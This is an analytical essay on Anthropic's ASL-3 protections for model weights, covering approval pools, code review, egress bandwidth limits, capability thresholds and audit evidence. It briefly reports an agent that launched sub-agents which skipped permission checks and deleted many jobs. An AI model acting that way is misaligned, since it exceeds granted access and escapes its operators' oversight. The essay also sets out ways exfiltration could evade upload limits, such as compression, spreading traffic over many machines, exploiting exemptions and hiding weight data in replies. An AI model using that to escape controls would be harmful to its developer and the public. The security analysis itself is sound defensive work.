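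The control also does not cover people who use a model without copying it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to hosted models. For roughly two weeks they could use it to reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block dangerous biological material. Anthropic received a tip in April 2026 and contained the problem within 90 minutes. The contractors did not need the weights and nobody took them, so strict approval for access to the weights would have made no difference.

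### Why the number of approvers matters

Requiring a second person's approval can make theft of the weights much less likely. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising any given employee account in a year and targets one engineer who can request the weights. If her account is enough to get them, the chance of theft is 1%. If a particular colleague must also approve her request, the attacker needs both accounts, and the chance falls to 1% of 1%, or 0.01%.

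That hundredfold improvement disappears if she can ask any of 50 colleagues. The attacker then needs her account and at least one of the 50. The chance that all 50 approvers' accounts stay safe is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times, which is about 60.5%, so the chance that at least one does not is about 39.5%. The joint chance is therefore:

0.01 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) ≈ 0.004, or about 0.4%

This is still better than 1%, but 40 times worse than with a single designated approver. The table gives the result for other numbers of approvers.

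| People who can approve her request | Yearly chance that the attacker gets both accounts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.10% |
| 50 | 0.39% |
| 200 | 0.87% |

With enough approvers, the second approval adds almost nothing against stolen accounts, because the attacker is nearly certain to have one of them already.

The size of the pool matters even more if the attacker doesn't care whose account makes the request. If 50 people can all request access and approve one another, the chance that an attacker gets at least two of their accounts in a year is about 8.9%. For a group of 10, the chance is about 0.4%, roughly one-twentieth as high.

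These figures assume that the accounts fail independently, so that losing one makes losing another no more likely. Real attacks often break this assumption. A thief may send the same fake login page to a whole team, or tamper with a program that everyone on it uses, which makes the true risk higher than calculated. The calculation also overstates the risk in one respect, because it counts an account stolen in January and another stolen in November as a success for the attacker, even if Anthropic recovered the first in February.

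Careless approvers can affect the chance of theft more than either correction does. Suppose the engineer has only one possible approver, who unknowingly accepts one in five fraudulent requests. An attacker who has taken over her account may then succeed without compromising the approver's, and the chance of theft rises from 0.01% to about 0.2%. A large pool of approvers makes this worse if the requester can choose whom to ask, because an intruder will look for the colleague who approves everything.

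A company should keep the group of approvers small and have the approval system choose who reviews each request. The group can't be too small, because engineers sometimes need help at night, and two people who handle every request may start approving without reading. Reducing the number of people who need the weights avoids this trade-off. Anthropic's 2024 plan to give researchers tools that work without direct access to the weights may therefore be as important as the approval system.

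Outsiders can't tell how well Anthropic does on this measure. The May 2025 report doesn't give the number of people who can approve a request or how often they refuse one. In the public version of the February 2026 report, Anthropic removed a footnote to its description of the control, citing public safety. The number of approvers would be useful to a thief, but outsiders need it to distinguish the 0.01% case from the 0.87% case.

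### Controls on devices and code

An approval system can be trusted only if the computers people use to reach it and the code it runs on can be trusted too. Anthropic protected the computers with allowlisting, which blocks every program that is not on an approved list. This includes new malware, which ordinary antivirus software can miss because it looks for programs already known to be harmful.

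Anthropic combined this with software that watches devices for suspicious behaviour, and said the two together block "less sophisticated malware". That limited claim seems right, because an attacker may exploit a flaw in an approved program, such as a web browser, or persuade an employee to hand over information without running any new program.

Anthropic also thinks other companies should control what runs on their machines. Version 3.4 of its policy makes recommendations for every developer whose models could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. It gives "centralized controls on third-party applications and software updates" as an example of a precaution against opportunistic theft. The recommendation does not mention two-party control, although Anthropic thought in 2023 that even small companies could adopt it.

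In its May 2025 report, Anthropic described new change management rules for the repositories that contain model weights and security systems. Some changes now need additional reviews, and particular teams own the most critical files. Engineers must also sign each change with a secret cryptographic key that ties it to its author. A signature makes it difficult to submit a change under someone else's name, but it doesn't show that the change is safe. A malicious engineer can sign harmful code, as can an intruder who has stolen an engineer's key.

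These rules also protect two-party control. An attacker who could edit the approval system undetected might exempt one account, then use it to access the weights without anyone's approval.

Anthropic used change management to defend against supply chain attacks, but reviewing its own changes does little if the developers of an outside software library have unknowingly shipped a harmful update. To address this, Anthropic also scanned the outside software it used, verified packages, and checked signatures when it built its programs.

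Extra reviews slow engineers down, so Anthropic had Claude help with routine ones, mainly for less sensitive files and small updates to changes that a reviewer had already approved. It is sensible to save time on these reviews, but an attacker might try to hide malicious code in the small updates, because people tend to look less closely at a change they have already accepted. A model's attention doesn't lapse in the same way, though an attacker may be able to write code that misleads it. The arrangement also means that Claude helps review code that protects its own weights.

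By February 2026, Anthropic had reported that people reviewed code before it entered the company's shared codebases, and that a Claude model checked proposed changes for common errors, obvious security flaws and differences between what a change was supposed to do and what it did. Automated tests checked that new code had not broken basic security rules, for example by letting two machines communicate when they should not.

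The automatic check applied mainly to infrastructure code, because researchers merged their experimental code into the main codebase less consistently. Human reviewers checked only some research code, though they covered most of the significant code used directly in developing models. This gap could be serious if experimental programs can read the weights, because an unreviewed program might copy them.

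When it activated the standard, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks. Any large company has some exceptions, such as for a laptop that needs an unapproved program or an old system that can't use the new login process. Anthropic did not say how many there were or which controls they affected. An exception for a test machine with no access to the weights may be harmless, but one for an account that can open them without a second approval would defeat the purpose of two-party control.

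## Limiting how fast data can leave

An intruder who takes over a server with standing access to the weights can get around two-party control, but still has to move the weights out. Egress bandwidth controls slow this last step by capping how much data can leave the secure systems each second, whether the sender is an engineer, a hijacked server or an AI agent.

When Anthropic activated the standard, it described the limit on outgoing data as "more unique to the goal of protecting model weights", because the limit depends on the weights being very large. Many of the other measures, including two-party control and allowlisting, followed the practice of other security-conscious organisations.

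### Why large files help the defender

Most secrets are small. A list of passwords can leave a company in a fraction of a second, and no tolerable speed limit would stop it. A large model's weights take much longer:

time = size / rate

A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), stored at two bytes each, would take up 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB). Network speeds are measured in bits, and a byte is eight bits, so a thief would have to move 16 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), that would take 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

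The table gives the time at lower speeds. Engineers often store weights less precisely to save memory, with some loss of quality, so the last column shows a copy at half a byte per parameter.

| Ceiling on outgoing data | Full copy (2 TB) | Squeezed copy (0.5 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
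| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 46 days |

Slowing a theft helps only if someone notices it. At 10 Gbit/s, the transfer may finish before an analyst opens the alert. At 1 Mbit/s, the thief has to keep access and send data continuously for six months, while the company replaces machines, changes passwords and reviews its logs.

The same formula gives the ceiling a company needs. If its security staff reliably find an intruder within three days, any ceiling below about 62 Mbit/s means they catch him before he has copied the whole 2 TB file. If they need 30 days, the ceiling has to be ten times lower. An incomplete copy is far less useful to him, since a model with half its parameters missing will not run properly.

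Anthropic hasn't published the sizes of its models or its limits on outgoing data, so outsiders can't put real numbers into the formula. The closest it has come is the phrase "multi-terabyte model weights" in its February 2026 Risk Report. That suggests files at least as large as the invented one.

### What Anthropic had in place in May 2025

In its report on the activation, Anthropic called the controls "preliminary" and more experimental than the other measures it highlighted. It expected to reach, "over time", limits low enough that even an attacker who had already compromised much of its systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being detected. Anthropic had a limit in place when the standard came into force, but did not say that the limit was already that low.

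The control already had a second use, detecting unusual traffic. If a machine that normally sends little data starts sending much more, security systems can block the traffic while someone investigates. This can work even with a high limit, provided the company knows what normal traffic looks like.

Anthropic called the control a "forcing function" for understanding how data left its internal systems, and reported learning a good deal from building it. Setting a sensible limit requires knowing what has to get through, which includes model replies and might include backups, error logs and research data. Once staff have accounted for those flows, they can spot an unexplained one and either close it or ask who set it up. Anthropic also said the exercise had improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. That is plausible even if the first limits were loose, though the company gave no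 figures.

A limit on how fast data can leave first appears in Anthropic's public documents in 2025. The closest measures in the 2023 policy are the rule that staff should reach weights through managed interfaces and the limit on queries per set of credentials. Anthropic also wanted to restrict outside services' direct access to weights. None of these measures caps the amount of data leaving a system. A query limit would not slow an intruder who copies files from a storage server, because he makes no queries to the model.

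The 2024 documents had no such limit either. That year, Anthropic proposed automatically detecting access to critical assets, which could alert staff to a theft but would not slow it. The limit is therefore a new control. Like two-party control, it also restrains engineers with approved access to the weights, even though the standard does not cover them.

### The traffic a service has to send

Anthropic can't use the table's 1 Mbit/s limit on systems that serve customers, because those systems also have to send replies.

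Suppose the invented model produces a million tokens a second across all its users. A token is a short piece of text. At a reasonable average of four bytes per token, the service sends out 4 megabytes (MB) a second, or 32 Mbit/s. A ceiling of 1 Mbit/s would let through about 3% of the replies, but at the 32 Mbit/s the service needs, the same connection could carry the whole 2 TB in under six days.

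A thief who used all of that capacity would cut off every customer, and somebody would notice. But demand varies over the day, and a fixed limit has to allow for the busiest hour. If the peak is 8 MB a second and the average is 4 MB, a thief could copy out the weights in under six days using only the unused capacity, without disrupting service. A better rule would compare the bytes leaving with the replies the service has recorded. The comparison has to be fairly exact, because an unexplained surplus of 5% of average traffic, or 0.2 MB a second, is enough to move the model in about 116 days.

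Ryan Greenblatt analyzed this problem in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, which Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published in February 2024, more than a year before Anthropic announced its control. He saw the main uncertainty as the ratio of a model's total lifetime output to the size of its weights. If that ratio is below one, a company could cap total uploads at less than the size of the weights and still serve its customers. An intruder could then never send a complete copy out over the network, no matter how long they tried.

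Greenblatt expected the ratio for a company's best model to be no more than a few orders of magnitude. He reasoned from the Chinchilla scaling laws, under which a developer gets the most from its computing budget by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. A company that handled vastly more tokens in use than in training would usually do better to spend more on training a stronger model. Also, most of the tokens a model handles are prompts, which don't need to be sent out. The invented service would send about 126 TB in a year, or 63 times the size of its weights, which is within his range. He thought the approach would work less well for cheaper models, which developers train for heavy use and which may produce far more text relative to their size.

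A ratio of 63 is too high for a strict cap, so he looked for ways to send less. The simplest is to keep data the customer doesn't need, such as rejected drafts and a model's intermediate reasoning, inside the data centre. Researchers who use the model heavily could work on machines next to it, and their results can often stay there.

His more ambitious idea is to compress the replies using a second, weaker model that the company could accept losing. Engineers train the weaker model to imitate the strong one and put copies of it inside and outside the protected zone. The strong model writes a reply inside the zone. Both copies of the weaker model make the same predictions about the next token, so the inner system only has to send enough information to correct the wrong predictions. The outer system then reconstructs the reply and passes it to the customer.

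In Greenblatt's optimistic case, each token would take a tenth of a bit to send. The invented service would need only 0.1 Mbit/s, and 2 TB would take about five years to send at that rate. Even at one bit per token, the service would stay within the 1 Mbit/s limit in the table, not counting the overhead of addressing and labelling each message.

He said the idea was speculative and that he is not a security expert. He put the chance at about 25% that upload limits could fairly cheaply stop anyone from stealing the weights without also getting past the data centre's physical security. He put about 60% on the weaker claim that compressing and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence. Anthropic's descriptions of its controls mention no such compression scheme, so its limits for customer-facing systems probably have to be high enough to let ordinary replies through.

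### Compression, extra exits and exceptions

Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size cuts the transfer time to a quarter. The thief can send at the same rate and stop sooner, so the traffic need not look any different from second to second. An alarm that went off after 1 TB had gone to a new destination would miss the 0.5 TB copy. A company should therefore set its limits by the smallest version of the model worth stealing. It may be able to detect the theft earlier, inside its network, because the thief has to read the full weights and write a smaller file before sending it. But if the company already keeps a compressed version for its own use, the thief can take that one and skip this step.

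Extra exits are a problem when the limit applies to each connection separately. Fifty machines that may each send 1 Mbit/s can together move the 2 TB file in under four days without exceeding their limits. Each machine's traffic would look unremarkable, so the company has to monitor the total across all of them and look for shared destinations. It also has to know about every exit. Anthropic's automated tests of its network rules help prevent new paths from opening by accident.

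Weights could leave through cloud storage without being counted as outgoing traffic, because copying a file from one storage location to another may not send anything through the connection where the company measures that traffic. In February 2026, Anthropic listed a separate control that prevents anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. The number of places to watch is also growing. According to a security blog's reading of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026), Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect, partly because new computing capacity is coming online at providers whose security varies in maturity.

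Exemptions are the most common weakness, and perhaps the hardest to avoid. A research team may need to move a large dataset or a partly trained model to another cluster, which could take weeks at 10 Mbit/s. If someone raises the limit on the team's machine to 10 Gbit/s for an afternoon, an attacker would have time to send out the 2 TB file several times. The theft would look like approved traffic in the monitoring records unless staff compared the amount of data and its destination with the team's request. They might find, for example, that the team asked to move 50 GB to a named cluster but 500 GB went somewhere else. An exemption should also expire automatically, as approved access to the weights does.

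An incident in the August 2026 report shows how an exception can go unnoticed. As ai.rud.is recounts it, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletions, not through its monitoring. The incident did not involve outgoing data, and a network meter should still count the bytes that an unlogged agent sends, unless the machine is also exempt from the meter.

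An intruder with enough control might also raise a limit that exists only as a software setting. Greenblatt suggested using cables that physically cannot carry data above a set rate, with several independent devices counting what passes through. Changing the limit would then require replacing equipment. He also proposed regularly rearranging the weights in ways that leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Pieces stolen over several months would no longer fit together unless the thief could undo each rearrangement.

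Attackers may also try to hide weight data in ordinary replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a method that limits how much data they could hide, by checking how likely the real model was to have produced each token.

Limiting bandwidth doesn't help if intruders run the model on the company's own machines, because the answers they want may take up less space than a photograph and no practical limit would stop them from getting out. Greenblatt considered this less bad than losing the weights, since the company can eventually find the intruders and cut off their access, but he still thought it could cause huge problems.

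### Disconnected networks

In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that it might eventually have to restrict weights and other key assets to airgapped networks, which have no connection to outside systems. It described bandwidth controls as a step in that direction that would help it prepare. This order makes sense because a company that has found every flow of data leaving a system, and reduced most of them, knows what will stop working when it disconnects the system.

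In its 2024 policy Anthropic had treated an isolated network only as a stopgap. Now it raised the idea as a possible long-term arrangement.

A disconnected network could hold a model that is still in training or awaiting release, but it can't serve the general public, because prompts have to come in and replies have to go out. One solution is to bring the users inside the network. Anthropic already offers Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user has a clearance and works within an accredited network. This works for a small group of officials but not for millions of customers. It can also leave the developer knowing less about how people use the model, and in February 2026 Anthropic reported that it did not monitor use of Claude Gov.

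A disconnected data centre also has to stop people from carrying the weights out. Two terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive, and bandwidth limits don't apply to someone who walks out with one. The data centre in Greenblatt's Redwood Research proposal therefore has thick walls and a single entrance. Guards search everyone who leaves, and maintenance staff work in groups whose members watch one another. Theft would still be possible, but the thief would have to be physically present, which excludes most of the criminals the ASL-3 Security Standard is meant to stop.

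### What Anthropic has reported since

Anthropic has mentioned egress bandwidth controls several times since activating them, without saying how far they have progressed. In its February 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed them first among ten notable measures and wrote that they made large-scale theft of weights "more time-consuming and detectable". It used the same words in that month's Risk Report and in its April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview.

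The 2026 wording omits "preliminary", which may mean that the control has matured or only that the description is shorter. The claim is also more modest than Anthropic's goal of May 2025, which was to make undetected theft very difficult. The 2026 claim is only that the limits make theft more time-consuming, which is true of almost any limit. It would still be accurate if Anthropic had merely lowered a ceiling from 10 to 5 Gbit/s, which would increase the time needed to copy the hypothetical model from 27 minutes to 53.

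The August 2026 report made progress harder to judge. ai.rud.is found that the bandwidth limits were still among the ten controls, but that Anthropic had redacted its caveats on six of the ten. Anthropic didn't identify the six, so the bandwidth limits may or may not be among them. In February, Anthropic had redacted only a footnote on two-party control.

Some of this secrecy is justified, because a thief who knew the exact limit could stay just below it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* gives the risk of informing attackers as one reason for withholding details. But the company could publish a ratio without revealing the limit or the size of any model. Outside testers already simulate attacks on Anthropic, so it could divide the time needed to copy its smallest useful set of weights at the current limit by the longest time those testers had gone unnoticed. A ratio of 20 would be good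 evidence that the control works, and a ratio below one would mean that a thief could finish copying the weights before anyone noticed.

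## Deciding that the standard applies and showing that it is met

Approvals, code reviews and limits on outgoing data cost money and slow researchers down, so Anthropic promised ASL-3 security only for models that had reached, or might have reached, a Capability Threshold. When the company released Claude Opus 4, the rules for deciding whether a model met this condition were in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was eight days old.

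### The trigger in May 2025

Two thresholds required the ASL-3 Security Standard. CBRN-3 concerns weapons, and AI R&D-4 concerns the automation of AI research. For CBRN-3, Anthropic compares what attackers could do with full access to the model against what they could do with the online resources of 2023. It assumes they have funding and up to a year, but start without specialised expertise. The fixed baseline prevents a new model from looking harmless merely because the previous one was nearly as capable.

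Anthropic treated a model as over a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below, so a model with inconclusive test results was treated as over. The company wrote that there might be "a substantial period" in which it could neither show that models were close to a threshold nor rule it out.

The full assessment is slow, so staff first run a quicker check to see whether it is needed. It is needed if a model has at least four times the "effective compute" of the last fully tested one, a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power, or if existing models have had six months of improvements, such as better fine-tuning. Staff must then map how someone could cause a catastrophe with the model, test for the skills involved, try as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw those skills out, and forecast how much results might improve before the next round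 of testing. They put the findings in a Capability Report, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer use to decide whether the standard applies.

Two months earlier, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) had added a second weapons threshold above CBRN-3 and split the threshold for AI research in two.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Security standard |
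|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons | ASL-3 |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme | ASL-4 expected |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher | ASL-3 |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | ASL-4 at least |

Anthropic quantified "dramatically" using the growth in the effective compute of leading models, which it estimated at about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. The estimate multiplies factors of 4.2 for more computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements after training. A model reaches AI R&D-5 if two years of such growth happen, or look likely to happen, in one year. That is a 1,225-fold increase (35 × 35), which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

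In October 2024 Anthropic expected that a model able to automate AI research would need protection against theft by states. After the March 2025 split, only AI R&D-5 required that protection. A rival government would presumably want a model that could replace Anthropic's junior researchers, but the standard required for such a model leaves targeted state attacks out of scope.

### If the standard is not ready

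Version 2.2 kept the stopgaps from 2024 in case a model needed ASL-3 security before Anthropic had put that security in place. The last resort was to delete the model's weights. Anthropic's leaders had to share any stopgap plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Anthropic also committed not to train other models that were at least as capable as the one needing protection. Staff would measure a new model's abilities during pretraining, the first and longest phase of training. If it matched the earlier model, they would pause training until the ASL-3 Security Standard was in place and the company had shown that it was sufficient. The Deployment Standard did not have to be ready. This makes sense because a model's weights can be stolen during training, before it has any customers who could misuse it.

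Under an escape clause in the policy, Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The reasoning was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the world's risk. If it did lower them, Anthropic would have to publicly acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic did not report using a stopgap or a pause for Claude Opus 4. Nor did it say when the new controls began to protect that model's weights. The weights existed before the release on 22 May, and staff had been testing versions of the model throughout its training, so a late start could matter.

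### Three models, two decisions

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's previous leading model, stayed at ASL-2. It did somewhat better than its predecessors on tasks that stand in for weapons work, and Anthropic concluded that later models would soon be near the threshold. The company then decided to protect its next most advanced model at ASL-3 whether or not tests showed this to be necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready before a model required them and to start finding their flaws.

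Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports the results for the next two models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The most direct test was a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. "Uplift" is the average score with the model divided by the average score without it.

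In another test, the models attempted two long virology tasks, each combining design work with laboratory protocols. Anthropic set two score thresholds. It could rule out the danger if a model scored below the lower threshold, and would treat the danger as shown if a model scored above the higher one.

| Test | Anthropic's marks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
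| Uplift in weapons planning | Acceptable up to 2.8×, significant added risk from 5× | 1.53× | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Virology task 1 | Ruled out below 0.50, shown above 0.80 | Lower than Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Virology task 2 | Same | Lower than Sonnet 4 | 0.635 | 0.72 |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 18 | 17 | 17 |

Claude Opus 4 scored above the upper threshold on one virology task but did no better than older models on the knowledge questions. Deloitte's biosecurity staff, who questioned the models over three days, thought Claude Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, but found that it made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers told Anthropic that it behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tried.

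Opus 4's uplift of 2.53× was below the 2.8× that Anthropic considered acceptable, but the company judged the result too close to rule out the danger. The scores support that judgment. The group without a model scored 25%, give or take 13 points, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. If the first group had scored 22.5%, the uplift would have been exactly 2.8×. At 12%, the bottom of the stated range, it would have been more than 5×. With groups this small, a few unusually good or bad participants could move the uplift across 2.8× or 5×.

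Epoch AI, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, asked whether Anthropic's evaluations supported its decision. Under the policy, the decision depended only on whether Anthropic could show that Opus 4 was safely below the threshold, and on these results it could not. The same results would be weak evidence that Opus 4 could help a novice build a weapon, because a written plan is a poor substitute for laboratory work, as Anthropic acknowledged, and every participant in the trial made at least one critical mistake.

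The same rule makes the decision on Claude Sonnet 4 harder to defend. Anthropic left it at ASL-2, describing its improvements as modest. But Sonnet 4 scored above the rule-out threshold on both virology tasks, in the middle range where Anthropic had committed to investigate further. Anthropic said the model remained below the threshold at which it would treat the danger as shown, but that doesn't rule the danger out. The uplift trial doesn't settle the question either. Sonnet 4's uplift would have been 3.5× if the group without a model had scored 12%, and the trial's participants used an early version of the model that was probably weaker than the final one.

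Other evidence supported leaving Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. Deloitte found the model about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly behind Opus 4, and Sonnet 4's measured uplift was well short of 2.8×. The decision was probably reasonable, but it depended more on judgement about the evidence as a whole than on any test that Sonnet 4 had clearly failed.

The AI R&D-4 threshold played no part in the activation. Opus 4 made some large gains on Anthropic's research tasks, including a roughly 73-fold speed-up of one piece of code, but did worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a newer set. All the researchers Anthropic surveyed agreed that it could not do an entry-level researcher's job. The system card confusingly calls this threshold "ASL-4 autonomy", although it required only ASL-3 security. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4 either, but conceded that ruling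 it out now took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 provisionally, reserving the right to return the model to ASL-2 if further tests showed that it was below the CBRN-3 threshold. It also had to check that ASL-3 was enough, and concluded that Opus 4 was still far from the CBRN-4 threshold. That conclusion helps justify excluding targeted state attacks from the security standard's scope, because Anthropic had made the exclusion depend on such a result.

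### The dispute over defining ASL-4

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3. On the day of the release, the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely published *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* in his newsletter, Obsolete. He accused the company of treating a model as ASL-3 without having kept that promise, and of quietly dropping the promise.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision had changed what the levels meant. Anthropic also rejected his suggestion that it could change its commitments whenever it liked, saying that changes require board approval and consultation with the trust. After publication, the company added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied in an update that the original promise had been more specific, because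 it also covered tests for warning signs.

Both sides are partly right. The CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 thresholds were in the policy before Opus 4 came out, and the system card describes tests for ASL-4 dangers, including two days of questioning by a bioengineering expert. So Anthropic had some basis for saying that the model did not need ASL-4. But some of the tests were rough. One set of biology questions had no clear pass mark, and Anthropic used it only as weak evidence. Anthropic had also still specified almost nothing about the ASL-4 safeguards. For CBRN-4, it wrote only that it planned to add more "in a future update".

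How much this matters depends on what "define ASL-4" meant. In 2023 a level was both a kind of model and the set of measures it needed, so a reader could fairly have expected Anthropic to define both. By May 2024 Anthropic described a narrower commitment. Before doing anything that required ASL-3, it would publish the capabilities for which ASL-3 was not enough and how it would test for them. Anthropic came close to meeting this narrower commitment.

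The better defence against the charge that Anthropic broke its promise is that the promise no longer existed. Anthropic withdrew it in version 2.1, arguing that Capability Thresholds do not fall naturally into levels, and committed instead to reconsidering the whole list of thresholds whenever it raised its safeguards. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the article suggested a weaker defence, wondering whether Anthropic had technically broken the promise, since it had only treated Opus 4 as though it had reached ASL-3. But a company that must act as though a model has crossed a threshold should also accept the duties that follow from crossing it.

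The withdrawal came seven weeks before the release, not in the October 2024 revision the spokesperson had cited. As for "quietly", the changelog inside the policy document plainly records the withdrawal, but the summary on Anthropic's policy page mentions the new commitment and leaves out the old one, so a reader who relied on the web page would have missed the change.

### Who decides that the standard is met

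After deciding to apply the standard, Anthropic had to show that its security met it. Staff make that case in a Safeguards Report for each required standard and add a recommendation on whether to release the model. The policy's glossary describes the report more loosely than the main text does, as covering the "planned implementation" of safeguards and evidence of their "expected effectiveness", which could include controls that are not yet running.

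The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make what the policy calls the "ultimate determination". Before going ahead, they share their decision, the report and any feedback on the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Neither body has a vote under this procedure, though a board that objected strongly could pressure the chief executive in other ways. If the two officers found the argument inadequate, Anthropic would have to restrict both the model's release and further training. Approval lasts at most a year, after which Anthropic must review the safeguards and approve them again.

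The Responsible Scaling Officer is in an awkward position because the same person oversees the policy's implementation, including whether it has enough resources, and helps judge whether that implementation is good enough. The officer also settles disputes about what the policy means. Internal teams comment on each report, and staff can report breaches anonymously and take complaints about the officer to the board. Outside experts have a less certain role. Their comments generally serve to improve future assessments, though on high-stakes questions the two officers "will likely" ask for them before deciding.

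Anthropic also promised to notify the US government when a model needed stronger protections than ASL-2, and to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. That review covers procedure but not "substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that staff wrote a Safeguards Report and that the right people received it, without considering whether a criminal group could steal the weights.

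Anthropic published more of its reasoning on misuse than on theft. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted version of the internal Safeguards Report for the Deployment Standard. It acknowledges that the standard can be read in several ways, explains which reading Anthropic chose, and argues that the company's safeguards meet it. It also reports that, of the 339 testers who got past an early version of the classifiers on a first question, only four did so on all eight.

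The public case on security, in the activation report, is thinner. In the report, Anthropic says it believes its deployment measures make it "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model, as the policy requires. The security section does not similarly say that the company is now "highly protected" against theft, or explain how Anthropic interpreted those words. It describes the measures, matches them to the criteria and lists further work. By activating the standard, Anthropic implied that its two officers had found the security sufficient, but the report does not include the argument that persuaded them.

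### The evidence on security

The headline figure of more than 100 new controls, like any such count, shows little more than effort. The other published evidence concerns staff, certificates and audits.

Anthropic had expected the standard to require roughly 5–10% of its employees. In May 2025 it put the share at 5.2%, just above the 5% minimum, and declared the commitment fulfilled. A year earlier it had reported around 8% in "security-adjacent areas" and predicted that the proportion would grow.

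The security team may have grown even as its share of staff fell. A company of 500 with 8% of its staff on security has 40 people in those jobs, and if it doubles in size while the share drops to 5.2%, it has 52. Anthropic did not give the headcount for either year, and it may have counted different jobs in each. Still, the prediction was wrong, and the share was just inside the expected range when the standard came into force. Share of staff is also a poor measure of security, because hiring in other departments, such as sales, lowers it.

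The company also listed four certifications. For SOC 2 Type 2, an auditor tests whether controls worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 covers how an organisation manages information security, ISO 42001 how it manages AI, and CSA STAR Level 2 the security of cloud services. All four require outside audits, and a careless company would struggle to get them all. But thousands of ordinary businesses hold such certificates, and none of the certifications tests whether a determined criminal group could copy several terabytes of weights. Anthropic had already named SOC 2 as part of its ASL-2 baseline, so that certificate is little evidence of the step up to ASL-3.

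Audits aimed at ASL-3 itself would be better evidence. Outside parties had audited the "initial ASL-3 design of controls", and Anthropic said they made important suggestions for improving it. It did not name the auditors, describe the suggestions or say how many it had adopted. A design audit also doesn't show whether the controls are enforced. An auditor could approve a rule that two people must agree to each request for the weights without finding an old server where the rule isn't enforced. Checking enforcement requires an audit of operation, in which someone samples real requests and looks at what happened. Under the policy, Anthropic expected to plan such an audit, but it did not report completing one for the ASL-3 controls. It also used outside penetration testers and simulated attacks but did not give the results.

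Anthropic's list of unfinished work is more informative than the certificates. The company wanted to reduce "exceptions and bypasses", measure better whether staff resolved exceptions on time, and treat risks sooner after they appeared. It also planned to automate more of its compliance checks and bring in outside experts more often. The item on metrics suggests that managers could not yet see clearly how long exceptions stayed open. The standard allows imperfect security and sets no limit on exceptions, so the list does not prove that the company fell short. The decision to approve the safeguards therefore depended on how many exceptions there were and what they exposed, but Anthropic did not publish either piece of information.

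### Two lists of excluded attackers

Checking whether Anthropic met the standard also requires knowing which attackers it was meant to stop, and the activation report is less precise about this than the policy. Besides two groups of insiders, the policy excludes only two kinds of attacker: state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. The report's summary lists the same insiders but describes the excluded outside attackers as "nation-state attackers" and "advanced persistent threat (APT)-level actors".

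Both phrases are broader than the policy's. A "nation-state attacker" could be running one of the untargeted campaigns that the policy covers, and the report's own list of attackers in scope includes "undifferentiated attacks from state-sponsored groups", so the two halves of its summary are in some tension. "APT" is the more troublesome label because security firms use it for skilled intruders who stay inside a network for a long time, and have applied it to far more than ten groups, including some criminal ones. Anthropic could therefore argue from the report's wording that a capable criminal gang outside the top ten is out of scope, even though the policy's wording includes it.

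The report's shorter list of attackers looks like loose summarising, not an attempt to change the standard. The report reprints the policy's text in an appendix, and only the policy is binding. The difference would be serious if the people who tested the controls worked from the shorter list, because they might have skipped attackers whom Anthropic had promised to stop.

The table sets the published evidence against each part of the standard.

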